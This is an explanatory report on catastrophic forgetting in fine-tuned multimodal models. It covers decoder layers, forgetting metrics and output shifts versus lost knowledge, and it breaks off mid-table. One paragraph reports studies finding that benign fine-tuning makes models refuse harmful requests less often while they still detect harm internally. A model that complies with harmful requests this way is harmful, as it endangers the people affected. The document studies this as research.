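# Catastrophic Forgetting in Fine-Tuned Multimodal Models and the Layers Most Vulnerable to It

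## How a multimodal model is built and what fine-tuning changes

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a neural network's existing abilities after further training on one new task. Researchers first described it in small networks in the late 1980s. It is now a problem for people who adapt multimodal models, which take an image and a text prompt and write text in reply. Such a model may at first be able to read signs, interpret charts and describe photographs. Its users then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a narrower set of examples, such as labelled photographs of birds. Afterwards it may be better at identifying birds but much worse at interpreting charts.

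*Model-Dowser* (Hwang, Nguyen and Kim, 2026) reports that forgetting is most severe when fine-tuning extends to the language model's layers nearest the input. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) instead traces most of the change in what a model tends to write to the last four or five layers. Judging between these findings requires knowing what the layers compute and what fine-tuning does to them.

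*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) credits Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen with formally introducing the idea of catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 they trained a small network on addition problems involving one, then on problems involving two, and found that the second round of training erased what the network had learned in the first. The network forgot because it learned the two sets in sequence; networks that practised old and new material together retained both.

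A possible remedy is therefore to mix the old examples in with the new. This is seldom possible with a pretrained model because, as Hwang and colleagues note, the company that collected the original training data often keeps them private. Qwen2, the language model in the example below, is typical. Its developer released the weights but not the more than 7 trillion tokens of text used to train them (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2 Technical Report*). The old abilities are also harder to list than a set of sums, so researchers can only sample them with benchmarks.

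### From picture to answer

LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model, is a useful example because Zhu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on it. It has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language decoder (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *LLaVA-OneVision*, 2024). Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a harbour with three boats and asks, "How many boats are there?"

The vision encoder, SigLIP, processes the photograph at 384 by 384 pixels and turns it into 729 vectors, one for each cell of a 27-by-27 grid. Each vector contains 1,152 numbers, according to measurements in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026). A vector from the middle of the grid might encode part of a hull, and one from the top row a patch of sky.

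The decoder works with vectors of 3,584 numbers, so the projector, a small two-layer network, converts each of the 729 image vectors to that length. A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies a vector of 3,584 numbers for each. The decoder receives the image and question vectors as one sequence, most of which comes from the image. Larger images take up even more of it. If the model cuts an image into four crops and adds a shrunken copy of the whole, the result is up to 5 × 729 = 3,645 visual tokens, and the model reduces their number by interpolation when they exceed a set limit.

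From this sequence the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary of about 152,000 entries. If "3" comes out on top, the model writes "3", appends it to the sequence and predicts again, until it produces a marker that ends the answer. In symbols, with $X_v$ for the image, $X_q$ for the question and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the answer tokens, the probability of a whole answer is the product

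$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Recent models still use this design. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) has a new encoder and a newer decoder, Qwen3-8B, but still connects them with a two-layer projector. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) differs slightly, because its projector first joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one. Some models, such as LLaMA-3.2, depart further. LLaMA-3.2 keeps the image out of the token sequence and feeds it in through separate cross-attention layers throughout the decoder, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains. Results about decoder layers in LLaVA-style models may not apply to such models.

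### Inside the decoder

The Qwen2 decoder in LLaVA-OneVision-7B is a stack of 28 layers with the same structure and different weights. At every position in the sequence there is a running vector of 3,584 numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice: first the output of an attention step, then the output of a feed-forward step, or MLP. Zhu and colleagues write layer $l$ as

$$a^{(l)} = \mathrm{MHA}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(r^{(l-1)})\big)$$

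$$f^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)})\big)$$

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

Here $r^{(l)}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ the attention output, $f^{(l)}$ the MLP output, and LN a normalisation that brings the vector to a standard scale. MHA stands for multi-head attention. Because every layer only adds, the final state is the initial state plus everything the layers contributed:

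$$r^{(L)} = r^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}\big)$$

The initial state $r^{(0)}$ holds the projected image vectors and the word vectors. A last matrix, $U$, turns the final state into one score per vocabulary token, $z = U^{\top} r^{(L)}$, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

Each layer's terms depend on the layers before it, even though the sum lists them separately. Layer 20, for example, computes its two terms from $r^{(19)}$, which contains whatever the first 19 layers added. Changing the weights of layer 3 therefore alters both the terms that layer 3 adds and the input to the 25 layers after it, whereas changing layer 28 alters only the last two terms of the sum.

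Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. With $x$ for the normalised input and $d_k$ for the length of a key vector, each attention head computes

$$Q = xW_Q,\quad K = xW_K,\quad V = xW_V,\quad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

and the layer's attention output is $(AV)W_O$. At the end of the harbour question, where the model must produce its first answer token, the query matrix $W_Q$ yields a vector that the head compares with the key vector of every earlier position. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one. If the positions with boats in them get high weights, then their value vectors, which come from $W_V$, dominate the mixture, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes that mixture into the residual stream. These four matrices are the attention projections. In this decoder 28 query heads run in parallel and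 share four sets of keys and values, so $W_K$ and $W_V$ are only a seventh the size of $W_Q$ and $W_O$.

The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\text{up}})\big)$$

The gate and up matrices each expand the 3,584 numbers to 18,944. The function $\phi$ lets large positive gate values through and pushes negative ones towards zero. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a near-zero gate value switches off the matching entry from the up matrix. One can think of the 18,944 entries as detectors for features of the input. The down matrix then converts the pattern of active features back into 3,584 numbers, which are added to the residual stream.

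Drawing on earlier studies of language models, Zhu and colleagues describe attention as routing information from the context and the MLP as a memory that pushes the model towards particular words. The equations allow these roles to overlap. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect where attention gets information, but $W_V$ affects what content it moves, and $W_O$ writes to the same stream as $W_{\text{down}}$. The split is therefore an empirical claim about trained models that needs experimental support.

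The parts differ greatly in size. Zhu and colleagues give these counts for LLaVA-OneVision-7B; the shares follow from them.

| Part | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | about 400 million | 5% |
| Projector | about 20 million | 0.2% |
| Attention projections, all 28 layers | about 822 million | 10% |
| MLP matrices, all 28 layers | about 5,703 million | 71% |
| Input word vectors | about 545 million | 7% |
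| Output matrix $U$ | about 545 million | 7% |

The MLPs have three matrices of 3,584 by 18,944 in each of 28 layers, for a total of 5.703 billion weights. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) gives the same total for Qwen2.5-7B, whose decoder has the same dimensions. The whole model has about 8 billion parameters, despite the "7B" in its name. A single decoder layer has about 233 million, more than half as many as the entire vision encoder. The difference in size between the MLPs and the attention projections matters when interpreting experiments, because comparing the effects of tuning each also means comparing 5.7 billion trainable weights with 0.8 billion.

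### Early and late layers

From here on, early layers are the decoder layers near the input, and late layers are those near the output. The more usual terms, "deep" and "shallow", are ambiguous because the literature uses them in opposite senses. In most writing on neural networks, a deep layer is one far from the input, but Hwang and colleagues count from the output. Their "shallow" fine-tuning updates only the last few decoder layers, and their "deeper" fine-tuning extends back towards the input, so the "deeper layers of the language decoder" in their abstract are early layers.

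Fine-tuning depth is the number of decoder layers that training updates, counted back from the output. Hwang and colleagues vary it in steps of four, up to all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and all 28 of a smaller model, NVILA-Lite-2B. At a depth of 20, training updates layers 13 to 32 of LLaVA and layers 9 to 28 of NVILA. Zhu and colleagues instead split their 28-layer decoder into two blocks, the first 23 layers and the last five, and tune one block while keeping the other fixed.

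### What a training step changes

Fine-tuning usually changes the numbers in the model's matrices but not its architecture. Each training example consists of an image, a prompt and a reference answer. The loss is higher when the model gives that answer a lower probability. It is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. If the reference answer to the harbour question is "3" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.2, the token adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it would add 0.69.

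An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which states for every trainable weight how the loss would respond to a small change in it. The update moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. In practice, each update averages the loss over a batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

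The two studies that disagree about layers also trained their models quite differently. Hwang and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples per task for five epochs, in batches of 128 and at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which makes roughly 390 updates per task. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision for a single epoch, in batches of 32 and at a quarter of that learning rate. Their counting task, with 36,140 examples, took about 1,130 updates.

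The loss measures only error on the new task. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model*, a survey of tuning methods, note that the default procedure does not account for the data the model learned from before. If changing a weight makes "3" more likely for the harbour but also makes the model worse at reading street signs, the gradient reflects only the first effect.

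The remaining choice is which weights to update. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) use "full fine-tuning" to mean updating every parameter of the model. Work on multimodal models often uses the term more loosely, to mean updating every weight in the layers chosen for training, and this report uses the looser sense from here on. Huang and colleagues describe the usual choice as the projector plus selected decoder layers, whereas Hwang and colleagues freeze the encoder and the projector and train only the last layers of the decoder. If only the last four of 28 layers are trained, the vectors that enter layer 25 for a given image and prompt do not change. A finer choice is to multiply the gradient by a mask of zeros and ones, so that only some of the weights within a layer change.

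LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original matrices fixed and trains small additions to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, Hu and colleagues add the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx,$$

with a constant scaling factor on the second term. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. One gate matrix in the Qwen2 decoder has 67.9 million weights; at rank 16 its two LoRA matrices have about 360,000 between them, or half a percent. $B$ starts at zero, so at the outset the model behaves exactly as it did before. After training one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the model at its old speed, or subtract it again and recover the original. But as long as the addition is in place it acts on every input, street signs included, so a model can forget under LoRA even though none of its original weights has changed.

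## What counts as forgetting and how it is scored

The usual way to find out what fine-tuning cost a model is to run the same benchmarks before and after it. Two scores matter. The target score is performance on the task used for fine-tuning. The held-out score is the average over general benchmarks that played no part in the fine-tuning. Forgetting is the drop in the held-out score:

$$F = A_{\text{held-out}}^{\text{before}} - A_{\text{held-out}}^{\text{after}}$$

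Hwang and colleagues' held-out score is the average of six benchmark scores. TextVQA and OCR-VQA require reading text in images, OKVQA requires outside knowledge, GQA asks about objects and their relations, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test run in English and Chinese, which count as two benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 61.0. After full fine-tuning of its last 20 decoder layers on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of everyday objects, it scores 29.2, so $F$ is about 32 points.

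An average score can make a model look worse at everything when it has lost ground on only some benchmarks. NVILA-Lite-2B, fine-tuned in the same way on the diagram questions of IconQA, fell from an average of 62.3 to 23.1. Its English MMBench score barely changed, from 78.1 to 78.0, and its Chinese MMBench score rose from 42.2 to 59.3. The whole loss came from the other four benchmarks, where the model scored between 0 and 1.1 after fine-tuning.

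There is no agreed size at which a drop becomes catastrophic, and a change of a few points on a single benchmark may be noise, so it is weak evidence of either forgetting or improvement. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on pathology questions and tested it on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 48.7% on one part of MMMU and fell from 48.4% to 45.0% on another.

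### Other things called forgetting

Much of the literature trains a model on several tasks in a row and asks whether the later ones damaged the earlier ones. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the score on task $i$ after the model has finished training on task $j$. With $T$ tasks, backward transfer is

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left( a_{i,T} - a_{i,i} \right)$$

*CoDe-LoRA* (2026) credits this measure to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017). A negative value means the model forgot. *CoRe-MoE* (2026), which tunes multimodal models on six tasks in sequence, averages five differences because no task follows the sixth. The sign varies between papers. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) reverses the subtraction, so a lower number is better.

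Backward transfer and $F$ also start from different baselines, which can change the result greatly. In figures that Li and colleagues reproduce from an earlier benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 32.3% of remote-sensing questions correctly before any fine-tuning and 80.7% after LoRA training on that domain. After further training on medicine, driving, science and finance, it answered 26.8% correctly. The loss is 54 points when measured from the moment the model learned the task, as in backward transfer, but only 5.5 points when measured from the original model.

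A model can also keep its performance on every fine-tuned task but lose general abilities, which backward transfer would not detect. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026), a study of text models, therefore reports both the average drop on earlier fine-tuned tasks and the drop from the original model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Only the MMLU drop measures catastrophic forgetting as defined here.

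In machine unlearning, a developer tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest, so a good test has to measure both. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) recommends testing every piece of knowledge twice, once with an image and once in text alone. If the model fails only when the question includes an image, the method has cut the link between the image and the concept, but the concept is still there. The same check would help with accidental forgetting, but all six benchmarks that Hwang and colleagues use rely on images.

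"Visual forgetting" is different because it happens while a model writes a single answer, with no change to its weights. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a decline in attention to the image during long chains of reasoning. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) finds that this attention peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and falls steadily afterward, while attention to the model's own earlier text grows. The image may hardly matter by the later stages. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025), removing it partway through the reasoning left a gap of only 2.2%.

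This can still produce wrong answers that look like lost ability. When Tian and colleagues sorted the errors of one reasoning model, Vision-R1, 55% were errors of perception, such as misread charts. Stopping the reasoning early recovered most of those, though the count is generous because it included any error where the model would have answered correctly at some earlier stopping point. Even so, comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning should take answer length into account. If the tuned model reasons at greater length, some of the drop may come from the extra text.

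### EMT, an early test

EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality) was, as far as its designers knew, the first test designed for forgetting in multimodal models. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) treated the whole model as an image classifier. They gave it a picture and a list of labels, asked what the object was, and told it to reply with only one label. Because the replies were often sentences, they used a second language model, GPT-3.5, to check whether each one matched the correct label. The pictures came from four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in ten and a hundred classes), and miniImagenet.

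Zhai and colleagues first compared several models with their own vision encoders. LLaVA-7B scored 56.7% on CIFAR-10, whereas its encoder, CLIP, scored 95.4% when used alone as a classifier. They count this gap as catastrophic forgetting, but it fits the definition above poorly because it compares two systems rather than one system at two times. The language decoder had never been able to classify those images, so the combined model seems never to have acquired the encoder's ability, rather than to have lost it.

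Their second experiment does compare accuracy before and after fine-tuning. They trained LLaVA-7B on CIFAR-100 for three epochs, updating only the projector, which in that early version was a single matrix. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was not in the training data, rose from 56.7% to 64.5% after the first epoch, then fell to 52.3% after the second and 31.5% after the third. Zhai and colleagues attribute the early gain to a better match between image vectors and word vectors, and the later decline to overfitting. The vision encoder was frozen, so its vectors for CIFAR-10 pictures did not change, and the damage arose after the encoder. When they also trained the decoder with LoRA, CIFAR-10 accuracy showed no early gain and fell to 3.3% after one epoch.

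The tuned models tended to answer with labels from their new training set whatever the question. A model trained on MNIST, shown an airplane, replied "The airplane is 8." GPT-3.5 marks that wrong. Zhai and colleagues also tried a more lenient rule, which turns the reply into a vector with CLIP's text encoder and picks the nearest permitted label. Under that rule the same reply counts as "airplane". The choice matters a great deal, as these CIFAR-10 accuracies for LLaVA-7B show:

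| Training (three epochs) | GPT-3.5 as judge | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 68.1% |
| MNIST, projector only | 9.3% | 80.9% |
| MNIST, projector and LoRA | 7.0% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-100, projector only | 31.5% | 45.3% |

For the projector trained on MNIST, the strict rule gives a loss of 47 points and the lenient rule a gain of 13. Neither rule is obviously right, because a person who asked for one label would not be satisfied with "The airplane is 8", but the model had evidently recognised the airplane. The decline after CIFAR-100 training is more robust because it appears under both rules, as does the small gain after the first epoch.

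EMT has narrower limits as well. Zhai and colleagues ran it on a random fifth of each dataset's training images, so scores on the fine-tuned dataset come from images the model had already seen in training. EMT also tests only object classification, so a model could score well after losing the ability to read a chart.

### Crossing images with questions

A drop on another dataset might come from the new images, the new kind of question or both. Li and colleagues designed a test to separate these. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 1.3 million multiple-choice questions made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each question asked for the class of the image and offered four options. To make the wrong options plausible, they drew them from the classes that CLIP rated most similar to the picture. Afterwards they tested the model on every combination of familiar and unfamiliar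 images with familiar and unfamiliar questions:

| | Familiar question ("What is the class of this image?") | Unfamiliar question |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar images** | ImageNet validation images, ImageNetV2: did the model learn the task? | ImageWikiQA: can it answer something else about the same sort of photograph? |
| **Unfamiliar images** | Flowers102, Caltech101, Stanford Cars: does classification carry over to other pictures? | MMMU, VMCBench: are its general abilities intact? |

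All the questions are multiple choice, and the model is told to answer with a single letter. This removes much of the ambiguity in EMT, where an unacceptable sentence could contain the correct label.

With all decoder weights trainable and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, accuracy in the bottom right cell fell by 33.6 points, from 61.8% to about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. At a tenth of that learning rate, accuracy in that cell fell by only 1.5 points, and accuracy in classifying unfamiliar images rose slightly, from 86.8% to 87.9%. Testing only with unfamiliar images would have made the run with the lower learning rate look almost harmless.

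The top right cell is evidence against that. ImageWikiQA pairs an ImageNet-style photograph with a question about, for example, the habitat of the animal in it. Accuracy there fell from 53.35% to 42.95% in the same gentle run. (One table in the paper gives a gain of 1.06 points for this cell, but that figure matches the result for unfamiliar images with the familiar question, so the column is probably mislabeled.) Li and colleagues argue that the model had learned to respond to such photographs by naming their class, a change in behavior that need not involve losing any facts.

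The grid also helps classify other experiments. Zhai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, which changed the pictures and the list of labels but still asked for the class of an object. That test is closest to the bottom left cell. The six held-out benchmarks that Hwang and colleagues used after training on ImageNet-R belong mostly in the bottom right. Neither test would isolate a loss like the one on ImageWikiQA. This gap matters in practice because people who fine-tune a model on photographs of birds are likely to keep showing it birds and ask it new things about them.

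### Combining held-out and target scores

Freezing the whole model would prevent all forgetting, so methods for limiting the damage also have to show that the model learned its new task. Hwang and colleagues combine the two requirements in two ways. With $U$ for the held-out score and $D$ for the target score, they report

$$\mathrm{Avg} = \frac{U + D}{2}, \qquad H = \frac{2UD}{U + D}$$

The second is the harmonic mean, or H-score. It stays low if either score is low, whereas a high target score can lift the arithmetic mean even if the held-out score is zero.

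Neither is a measure of forgetting. LLaVA-1.5-7B before fine-tuning has a held-out score of 61.0 and a target score of 16.3 on ImageNet-R, so

$$H = \frac{2 \times 61.0 \times 16.3}{61.0 + 16.3} \approx 26$$

After full fine-tuning of the model's last 20 layers, its held-out score is 29.2 and its target score is 89.7, which gives an H-score of 44. The H-score rose by 18 points even though the model lost half its held-out score. The held-out score could have dropped to about 15 before the H-score fell back to its original value. The arithmetic mean is even less sensitive to forgetting. It is 38.7 for the original model, and would be higher for a fine-tuned model with a held-out score of zero and the same target score of 89.7.

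This happens because the harmonic mean is most sensitive to the lower score. A small change in $D$ moves $H$ by $(U/D)^2$ times as much as the same change in $U$. For the original model that ratio is 14, so one extra point on ImageNet-R raises $H$ as much as 14 held-out points. After fine-tuning, one held-out point raises $H$ more than nine target points do. The H-score is therefore reasonable for comparing fine-tuned models that learned the task about equally well. On ImageNet-R, five of the six methods that Hwang and colleagues tried on LLaVA reached target scores between 84 and 90, so differences in their H-scores mostly reflect differences in forgetting. But the H-score is a poor way to compare any of them with the original model. In the extreme case, IconQA, the original LLaVA has a target score of 0.1, so its H-score is 0.3 although it has forgotten nothing.

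Hwang and colleagues use CIDEr as the target score for captioning tasks, which complicates the H-score because CIDEr can exceed 100. CIDEr compares the phrases in a generated caption with those in captions that people wrote for the same image, and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. On the captioning dataset COCO, their own method, which updates a tenth of the weights in the last 20 layers, reached a CIDEr of 123.6 and a held-out score of 59.1, for an H-score of 79.9. A classifier with the same held-out score could not exceed an H-score of 74.3, even if it got every answer right on the target task.

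Full fine-tuning on COCO had an H-score of 72.9, seven points below the sparse method's, but most of that gap comes from the sparse method's better captions, not from extra forgetting. Full fine-tuning's held-out score was 57.3, less than two points below the sparse method's, and its CIDEr was 100.0. If its captions had been as good as the sparse method's, its H-score would have been 78.3. It is safer to read the held-out drop and the target score separately, and to use the H-score only as a summary within one task.

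### How large the losses can be

Forgetting can affect abilities that don't involve images. In *LINGUDISTILL*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) continued training a small vision-language model (460 million parameters) on 17 image-and-text datasets. They then tested it on two text-only benchmarks: ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The average score fell from 0.444 to 0.382, a relative loss of 14%.

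HellaSwag fell from 0.405 to 0.326. Guessing among its four options would score 0.25, so the model's margin over guessing roughly halved. Scores on documents and text in images fell less, by about 6% in relative terms. Training on only the eight most language-heavy of the 17 datasets hardly helped, with a text-only average of 0.384. The starting model could already handle images, so these figures leave out whatever the original language model lost in becoming multimodal. Irawan and colleagues ran each variant only once, on one small model.

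Training for robot control can cause a much larger drop. Vision-language-action models start from a multimodal model and learn to turn camera images and instructions into movements. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B before and after such training, using POPE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a given object is present in an image. The score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. It still fell steeply when the training data combined equal parts robot data and general questions about images.

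A POPE score of 0.04% is too low to show how well a model perceives images. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed without seeing the images would get about half of them right. To score near zero, a model must either be wrong almost every time or, far more plausibly, have stopped producing answers that the scorer can recognise as yes or no. Training that optimises only robot actions does not reward a model for writing readable replies. The model has certainly lost the ability to answer, which makes it useless for questions about images, but a different test would be needed to measure how much it can still perceive.

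A model may also become less likely to refuse harmful requests. None of these held-out averages would show this, because none of the benchmarks contains such requests. For harmless fine-tuning, the closest evidence comes from other kinds of model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds that audio models refuse less after training on harmless data, although they can still detect harmful content internally. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern across 138 fine-tuned text models of up to 32 billion parameters, contrary to an earlier claim that fine-tuning erases text models' ability to detect harm as well as their ability to refuse. Models that take images could plausibly behave the same way, but the evidence for them is less direct. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment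 in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) finds a loss of safety in a vision-language model, but that model had learned harmful behaviour from its training data.

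## Lost knowledge and changed answers

A model that still detects a harmful request but no longer refuses it has kept its knowledge but changed its response. The same can happen with ordinary questions. Suppose that, after fine-tuning on bird photographs, the model from the harbour example answers "boat" when a user asks how many boats there are. A benchmark marks this answer wrong whether the model can no longer count or still counts as well as before but has learned to name whatever is in the image.

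Such a habit is an output shift, a change in which tokens the model tends to produce, whatever the question. Researchers distinguish it from lost knowledge in different terms. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when a text model still has the knowledge but has lost its alignment with the task, roughly its readiness to apply that knowledge to it. They found that the first training steps on a new task can cause this loss, and they reduced it by freezing the layers nearest the input. In *SEFE*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) study multimodal models and call forgetting "superficial" when an answer has the wrong form and "essential" when the form is right but the content is wrong.

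The difference matters to anyone who has to repair a model. A changed habit may yield to a reworded prompt or some varied training examples, whereas lost knowledge has to be taught again, usually without the original data. The two explanations also predict different results in experiments:

| Test | If the knowledge is gone | If only the answers have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Train on something unrelated | Old scores stay low | Old scores can return |
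| Retrain on the old task | About as slow as the first time | Much faster |
| Probe the model's internal vectors with a simple classifier | The classifier fails too | The classifier finds the right answer |
| Look at the errors | Well-formed but wrong, with scores near guessing | In the style of the new task, with scores that can fall below guessing |

The last row is the easiest to check from published results. A score far below guessing, such as the POPE score of 0.04% after robot training, suggests that the scorer could not accept the replies. Probing takes more work, and it shows only that the information is present, not that the model can still use it. Even so, *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which probes often recovered old tasks that a network's outputs no longer solved.

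### Numbers in the captions

Zhu and colleagues tested for an output shift directly. They trained LLaVA-OneVision to count objects in photographs, a task in which every reference answer states a number. At intervals during training they had the model caption 100 images from another dataset, none of which called for counting. If the training had taught the model to favour numbers in general, numbers should have become more likely in the captions too.

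Their measure is the numeric-token bias. After $s$ training steps, a single caption $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for an image $I$ has the score

$$b_s(I) = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n}, \qquad m_t = \max_{c \in N} P_s(c \mid I, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

$N$ is a list of 38 numeric tokens, including the ten digits and words such as "two" and "twenty", and $P_s$ is the model's probability for the next token. So $m_t$ is the probability of the most likely numeric token at position $t$, whether or not the model generates it. The numeric-token bias is the average of $b_s(I)$ over the 100 images. If a caption has ten tokens, and the most likely numeric token has a probability of 0.9 at one position and 0.01 at the other nine, then $b_s(I)$ is (0.9 + 9 × 0.01) / 10, or about 0.1. If the probability were 0.01 at all ten positions, $b_s(I)$ would be 0.01.

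When Zhu and colleagues trained the whole decoder or all of its MLP matrices, the bias rose sharply and the held-out score fell. Both stayed near their starting values when the researchers trained only the attention projections. Across checkpoints and training methods, the Spearman correlation between the bias and the held-out score was −0.84. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that models with more bias always had lower scores.

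That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the points are successive checkpoints of the same few runs, and anything that grows steadily during a damaging run would correlate with the loss, whether or not it caused the loss. But Zhu and colleagues had guessed that a shift in outputs was responsible after seeing held-out scores fall and recover, and they designed the caption test to check that guess, not to explain a correlation they had already found.

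The original model described one picture as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles." After counting training that updated the MLPs, it wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It still recognised the boots and their colours. Another picture shows a bed with a tan headboard and white pillows. The model with a fully trained decoder wrote "There is 1 pillows in this image," leaving out the bed. The counting habit had changed what the model reported as well as how it phrased it, so the caption does not show whether the model had detected the bed.

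### Recovery without rehearsal

In their longer experiments Zhu and colleagues trained models on five tasks in a row: identifying birds, counting, answering medical questions, reading text in images and reading clocks. They never mixed in examples from earlier tasks or from the held-out benchmarks. Their held-out score averages eight benchmarks, which include questions about diagrams, charts, documents and science. When they trained every part of LLaVA-OneVision, this score fell from 76 to 63 after counting and then returned to 74 after the medical questions. The same sequence on two other models gave these held-out scores:

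| Model, all parts trained | Original | Birds | Counting | Medical | Reading text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 76.4 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 65.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 59.8 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 49.7 | 52.7 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 77.9 | 70.0 | 15.3 | 50.8 | 71.5 | 60.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision's score on ChartQA rose from 63.8 to 77.9 during the medical training stage, even though the medical data contain no charts. The model is very unlikely to have learned to read charts from medical images, so it must have kept most of that ability but been unable to use it. The recovery does not depend on medical questions in particular. In a different task order, where bird identification followed counting, the methods that had forgotten the most also recovered.

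Zhu and colleagues also tracked the numeric-token bias through the first three stages. The bias jumped during counting and receded during the medical training, as the held-out score recovered. This supports their explanation better than the correlation does, because the bias and the score changed together in both directions.

Qwen2.5-VL gives the clearest case of hidden knowledge. The original model identified 81.4% of birds correctly, and the first stage of fine-tuning raised this to 93.5%. The questions offer 32 species, so guessing would score about 3%. The model scored 0.2% after training on counting, 12.1% after the medical questions, and 92.6% after training on text in images. It had seen no labelled birds since the first stage, so even what it had learned about birds by fine-tuning had survived a stage in which its score was almost zero.

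The pattern across benchmarks also fits an output shift. After training on counting, this model scored 0.1% on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams, and 0.0% on MMStar and SeedBench, which are also multiple choice. It still scored 54.2% on ChartQA, where many of the answers are numbers. In a second run, which trained only the decoder, the ChartQA score rose from 41.9% to 49.1% during counting training, while AI2D fell from 77.4% to zero. A general loss of vision or reasoning would have sharply lowered the ChartQA scores too.

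LLaVA-OneVision's results are less consistent. After fine-tuning on counting, its scores on MMStar and SeedBench fell by only about a point, but its scores on AI2D and ScienceQA, which also use multiple choice, fell by 23 and 19 points. Its ChartQA score fell by more than 16 points. A simple tendency to answer with numbers does not explain why some multiple-choice scores fell so much more than others. The wording of the prompts may matter, since the tendency can appear under one instruction and not another, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

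### When an average of 23 hides a format change

In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, full fine-tuning on IconQA cut NVILA-Lite-2B's held-out average to 23.1, which suggests a ruined model. Grouping the benchmarks by their usual form of answer suggests something else:

| Benchmark | Usual form of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Word or phrase | 70.8 | 0.0 |
| OKVQA | Word or phrase | 51.2 | 0.1 |
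| OCR-VQA | Word or phrase | 69.4 | 1.1 |
| GQA | Word or phrase | 62.3 | 0.0 |
| MMBench (English) | Choice of option | 78.1 | 78.0 |
| MMBench (Chinese) | Choice of option | 42.2 | 59.3 |

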